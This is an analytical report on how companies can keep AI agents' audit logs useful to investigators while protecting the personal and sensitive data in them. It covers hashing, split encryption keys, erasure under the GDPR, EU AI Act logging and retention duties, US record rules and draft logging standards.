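The disclosure ledger could have stopped the staffing briefing, but its entry would also have contained the draft, the list of new employees and a note that the text links a named colleague to an illness. Anyone who opened the entry would learn the information that the reviewer had withheld from 640 managers.

The full audit trail is even more sensitive, because it covers every task. If the company's agents produce 1,000 texts a week, six months of complete logs hold the prompts, sources and outputs behind 26,000 texts from every department. Under the join rule, the log becomes Restricted as soon as one agent reads one Restricted file. It may deserve a higher label than anything it records, because it is itself a compilation. Leaving out the contents helps only partly. For example, if file names show that an agent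 read an office's lease, its staff list and the severance policy on the same morning, a reader may guess that the office will close.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes auditability among its ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did. The report recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. It also cites Google's warning that such logs attract attackers and need their own protection. Its section on auditability doesn't discuss how much detail a company should leave out of its logs for the sake of security.

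### Keeping content out of the log

Each way of making the log less sensitive takes something away from an investigator.

| Method | What an ordinary reader of the log sees | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "Staff survey, version 3" | The text, if someone has deleted that version |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the text | Everything except the ability to confirm a copy found elsewhere |
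| Redaction | The text without names, passwords or other chosen details | The removed details, permanently |
| Separate encryption | Scrambled text | Some time, or the whole text if the key is lost |
| Split access | Times, tools and outcomes | Time, because a second person has to agree |

The log only needs to point to source files such as the survey, which stay in their own systems under their own permissions. But a draft by the agent that a reviewer stopped may exist nowhere else. The company can keep that draft in the separate store for raw content that Sharif's log format allows, and link it to its log entry by the entry's identifier.

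Redaction is right for passwords, since no investigator needs a working one. It is a poor choice for names in the briefing case, because the complaint is about a name. Software could replace each name with a fixed pseudonym such as "Employee 4821", which would let an investigator follow one person through the directory, calendar and email. But a reader who also saw the person's office, profession and starting month could still identify them.

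Removing credentials completely also makes it harder to connect related evidence. Identical credentials helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their evidence in July 2026. Deleting them from the log would have lost that connection, but replacing them with hashes would have preserved it.

### What a hash gives away

A plain hash hides an access key well because the key is long and random, but most values in an office log are short or predictable, which makes them easier to guess. The content fingerprint in Sharif's draft, a hash of everything involved in an action, protects the original data only if nobody can guess it, although the draft asserts that nobody can recover the data from the hash.

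If the log stores the hash of a name the agent looked up, anyone with the staff directory can hash all 10,000 names and find the match. This takes a laptop a fraction of a second. A nine-digit identity number has a billion possible values, and a computer that does ten million hashes a second can try them all in 100 seconds. A reader can even guess a one-page briefing if they know the standard wording and lack only the name.

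The example log in Sharif's draft illustrates this. Its abbreviated hashes, which are probably placeholders, match the well-known SHA-256 hashes of an empty text (for one tool's arguments), the word "test" (for the input) and the character "1" (for the agent's reasoning).

The usual remedy is to add a long random value r before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ value)

The company keeps r outside the log, so only someone who obtains it, such as an investigator, can test a guess at the name. But the same name now produces a different result in every entry, so the investigator can't search the log for everything about one person. A keyed hash keeps such searches possible because it uses one secret key throughout. However, any reader can then see that the same unknown person appears in, say, 40 entries, and the dates of those entries may be enough to identify the person.

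### Who may open an entry

Encryption keeps the log's content complete but makes it unreadable without a key. An administrator who runs the log and also holds the keys can still read the content. If the personnel department holds the keys instead, it controls the evidence about its own manager's agent.

The company can avoid both problems by splitting the key, with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42. The software picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 42 + 5x. The head of security receives the point (1, 47), the personnel department (2, 52) and a staff representative (3, 57). Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the key where x = 0. Nobody can work out the key from one point alone, because every possible key has a line that passes through that point. Real systems use the same principle with very large numbers and arithmetic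 with remainders.

Getting approval takes time, which matters when an alert arrives at night. Responders should therefore be able to read times, tools and outcomes without it. These are often enough to decide whether to stop a run, and responders can ask for the content afterwards.

Whenever someone opens an entry in the audit trail, the system should record who read it, when and why in a separate access log that readers can't edit. Otherwise the company can't tell whether someone read the entry for an investigation or out of curiosity about a colleague. The access log needs protection too, since it shows who is under investigation, but it is much smaller than the audit trail and contains no prompts or documents.

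The same rules should cover AI reviewers. An agent that searches the log reads thousands of runs, so it needs its own audit trail, and its report needs an inference test before anyone circulates it.

People outside the security team also have reasons to read the log. Bengio and colleagues describe an OpenAI proposal for a ledger in which users can check what an agent did for them. That would help the manager who scheduled the briefing, but not the employee whose illness the briefing disclosed, because the employee never used the agent. EU data protection law gives that employee a right to a copy of their personal data, so the company would have to find the relevant entries and protect other people's information in them.

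### Erasing content from a chain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right, under certain conditions, to ask a company to erase data about them. A hash chain is designed to expose deletions, so it seems to conflict with this right.

Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original identifier and time and records the date of the deletion and the reason for it. Because the content has changed, the hash in the next entry no longer matches, so the tombstone also stores the original entry's hash, and the checking software accepts the break.

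A tombstone shows that someone deleted an entry, but not that the stated reason was true. An administrator could delete the blocked first email and call it a privacy request. The draft also recommends keeping the content fingerprint so that the company can later prove what the erased content was. But if the content is guessable, anyone else with the fingerprint can test guesses against it and confirm what was erased, so the erasure has largely failed.

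Destroying a key works better. The harness encrypts the content of each entry with its own random key k_i, and the chain covers only the encrypted version:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ details_i ‖ E(k_i, content_i))

Here E is the encryption, and the details are fields such as the time and the tool. To erase the content, the company destroys k_i. The encrypted text stays in place, so every hash and every published root still matches, but nobody can read the text any more.

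This works only if no copy of the key survives, including in backups, and the encryption remains unbroken for as long as the encrypted text exists. The details left readable must not identify the person either. An administrator could also destroy a key to hide misconduct, so each destruction should require a second person's approval and create its own log entry.

Whether this legally counts as erasure is less certain. The GDPR doesn't prescribe a technique. It treats data as personal if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, so scrambled text without a key is arguably no longer personal data. A regulator might still object that the company has kept data that future computers could unscramble. The cautious course is to destroy the key at once and delete the scrambled text when the log's retention period ends.

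Finding the right entries may be harder than erasing them. Sharif's draft requires companies to identify entries that contain personal data, even in hashed form, and to act on a request within 30 days. To erase everything about the survey comment's author, the company would have to know which entries concern that person, including entries that don't name them. An index linking people to entries would make these easy to find, but it would be one of the company's most sensitive files.

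A log entry also often concerns several people, so erasing it for one may destroy evidence that another needs. The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The company could therefore keep the briefing entry while the complaint is open, and the employee probably wants that too.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after its release, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

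Article 12 names specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant. Bengio and colleagues write that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 supports only part of that claim, because it doesn't mention protection against tampering or require anyone to store prompts or outputs.

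Two further articles set the retention period. Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, covers providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the records that EU financial law requires.

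The six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure, however, doesn't apply to data that a company is legally required to keep. Because each rule makes an exception for the other, a company has to decide for itself which parts of a log entry it must keep. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen treats six months as a baseline for retention schedules. That is reasonable for the events that must be logged under Article 12, but it's a weak justification for keeping every prompt.

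None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. Few agents are likely to keep this exemption for long, because they receive new models and tools so often.

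Sharif's draft appeared three weeks after the postponement took effect but still gives August 2026 as the starting date. It also wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12. Its recommendation to keep logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others is sensible, but companies should check their legal duties in the official texts.

### Agents outside the high-risk class

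An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is a listed use in one of eight areas, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard names as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. An agent that writes software, books travel or summarises market reports is normally not high-risk, however much freedom it has. The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only as a category for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

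The staffing briefing is a borderline case. A weekly headcount is probably not a high-risk use, even though it concerns employees. If the company used the same agent to evaluate staff or decide on promotions, the agent would almost certainly be high-risk.

Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends on how its provider describes it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as suitable for almost anything is high-risk unless its documents consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses. A customer who gives an ordinary agent a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 19.

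According to law firms' summaries, the draft guidelines rule out two other ways to avoid the classification. Arthur Cox reports that having a person involved doesn't change a system's classification, and Gowling WLG reports that authorities should assess a group of connected agents as a whole. A system in one of the eight areas is exempt if it doesn't materially influence decisions, but this exception is narrow and the provider has to document it. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, so only the courts can settle how the law applies to a general office agent.

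### Two American rules

Some industries have much longer retention periods. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or themselves) to keep their business communications for at least three years and some other records for six. An amendment that took effect in 2023 lets them use either storage that prevents changes or a system that records every change and deletion so that they can recreate the original record.

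If a broker-dealer's agent emails a client about a trade, the firm has to keep the email, and destroying the email's encryption key after six months would break that requirement. The reasoning the agent wrote beforehand less clearly counts as a communication the firm must keep. The firm should encrypt the email and the reasoning with separate keys, so that it can erase the reasoning without losing the email.

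Executive Order 13526, which also contains the compilation rule, requires a government document derived from classified sources to show who derived it, its sources and their markings. The document takes the latest declassification date among its sources. If an agent summarises one Secret report due for declassification in 2031 and another due in 2044, the summary stays Secret until 2044, much as a join keeps the more restrictive of two labels.

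A good audit trail could fill in the sources and dates automatically, but not the responsible person. The order is written on the assumption that a person derived the document, so someone has to check the agent's draft and be named as responsible for it. If the log of that run contained the reports' text, it would also need to be handled as Secret.

### Standards in draft

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The German engineering association VDE summarised an earlier draft in *EU AI Act* (2025), which describes three occasions for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Error entries should include failed operations, retries and fallbacks, which agent logs often omit.

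Under the draft, companies should store long term only the logs they need for legal or regulatory purposes, and must decide who may read, write or delete them. They may give a log to an outsider only if the recipient can protect it and will delete it when it is no longer needed. But the draft doesn't prescribe a fixed format, so two companies could follow it and still produce logs that an investigator can't easily combine.

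A European standard, prEN 18229-1, will connect this work to Article 12. Once the EU formally recognises it, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* page, the draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. Even if it is published on schedule, companies would have only six months to apply it before the first duties begin.

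In the United States, NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Bengio and colleagues report that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has asked for public comments on agent security, treating threats among several agents as a separate subject, and that NIST plans reports on security controls for AI systems. The request for comments does not set a retention period for companies to follow. China's national computer emergency team has given more direct guidance, calling for complete operational audit logs for OpenClaw, the open-source assistant.

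### Logs that expire before anyone asks

Many logs disappear long before any legal deadline. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigations into AI tools that employees used without approval. New entries start to overwrite old ones immediately. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what left the company and when, but they are usually lost first. In many cases, organisations have spent three days looking for logs before reporting that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. Wityak gives no figures, and LevelBlue sells help with such incidents, but the Copilot faults show that software makers can be mistaken about their own logs too.

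Suppliers' default retention periods can also be too short. Microsoft's standard audit log has kept entries for 180 days by default since late 2023, one to four days short of six months. According to its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI normally kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers shouldn't treat such a copy as their archive, because the provider keeps it for its own purposes and deletes it on its own schedule.

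Six months may also be too short. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in its records within 55 days, but its wider search, under way in September 2026, went back to November 2025. A company that deleted everything after six months would have lost the first several months of that evidence.

The staffing company could keep different parts of an entry for different periods. It might destroy the keys to prompts and documents after a year but keep times, tools, recipients and hashes for three years. In the second year, an investigator could still show that the agent had emailed 640 managers, but not what the email said unless a recipient had kept a copy. When a complaint arrives, the company should suspend deletion of the logs for the runs it concerns, including those of the mail server and other systems, which may be deleted sooner. Wityak advises companies that decide not to fix a known weakness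 to write down why and when they will review the decision. The same advice applies to decisions to delete log data.

A retention period is hardest to set for the disclosure ledger. Managers who received the April list of new employees may keep it in their mailboxes for years. If the company deletes the list from the ledger after six months, an inference test in November will pass a briefing that any of those managers can still combine with the list. The company could instead replace the list with a short description, such as "names, offices and professions of March's new employees, sent to all managers". The description reveals much less, but a reviewer could still tell from it that a comment from someone who started in March is no longer anonymous.
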